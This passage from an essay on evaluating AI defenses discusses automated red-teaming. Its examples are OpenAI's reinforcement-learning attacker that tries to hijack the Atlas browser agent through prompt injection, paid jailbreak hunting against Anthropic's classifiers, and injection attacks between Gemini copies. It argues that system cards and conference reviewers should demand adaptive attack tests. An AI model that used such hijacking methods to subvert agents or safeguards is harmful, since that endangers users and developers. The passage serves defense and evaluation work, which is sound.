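Large developers can afford stronger tests. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained with reinforcement learning, that looks for ways to hijack the browser agent so that the company can fix them before real attackers exploit them. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* quotes the company's aim to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation". This aim is close to Jain's standard, and outsiders could check whether OpenAI meets it if the company published the cost of a successful attack on each version.

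Anthropic has opened its classifiers to paid attackers and the public, and has reported the jailbreaks they found. Google DeepMind has published how often prompt injections written by one copy of Gemini 4 Argon succeed against another. Developers could put such results in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. To be useful, a system card would have to state how many attempts the attacker had and whether the product's separate defenses were running.

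Conferences could require an adaptive test before they accept a paper on a new defense. USENIX Security accepted the study by Nasr and colleagues for 2026, which suggests that its reviewers take the criticism seriously, but this doesn't oblige other authors to run such tests. A requirement alone might not achieve much, since almost all the image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had come with an adaptive test. Reviewers would also have to judge whether the test was a serious attempt to break the defense, for instance by checking whether the attack succeeds on the undefended model and whether more attempts still raise its success rate.
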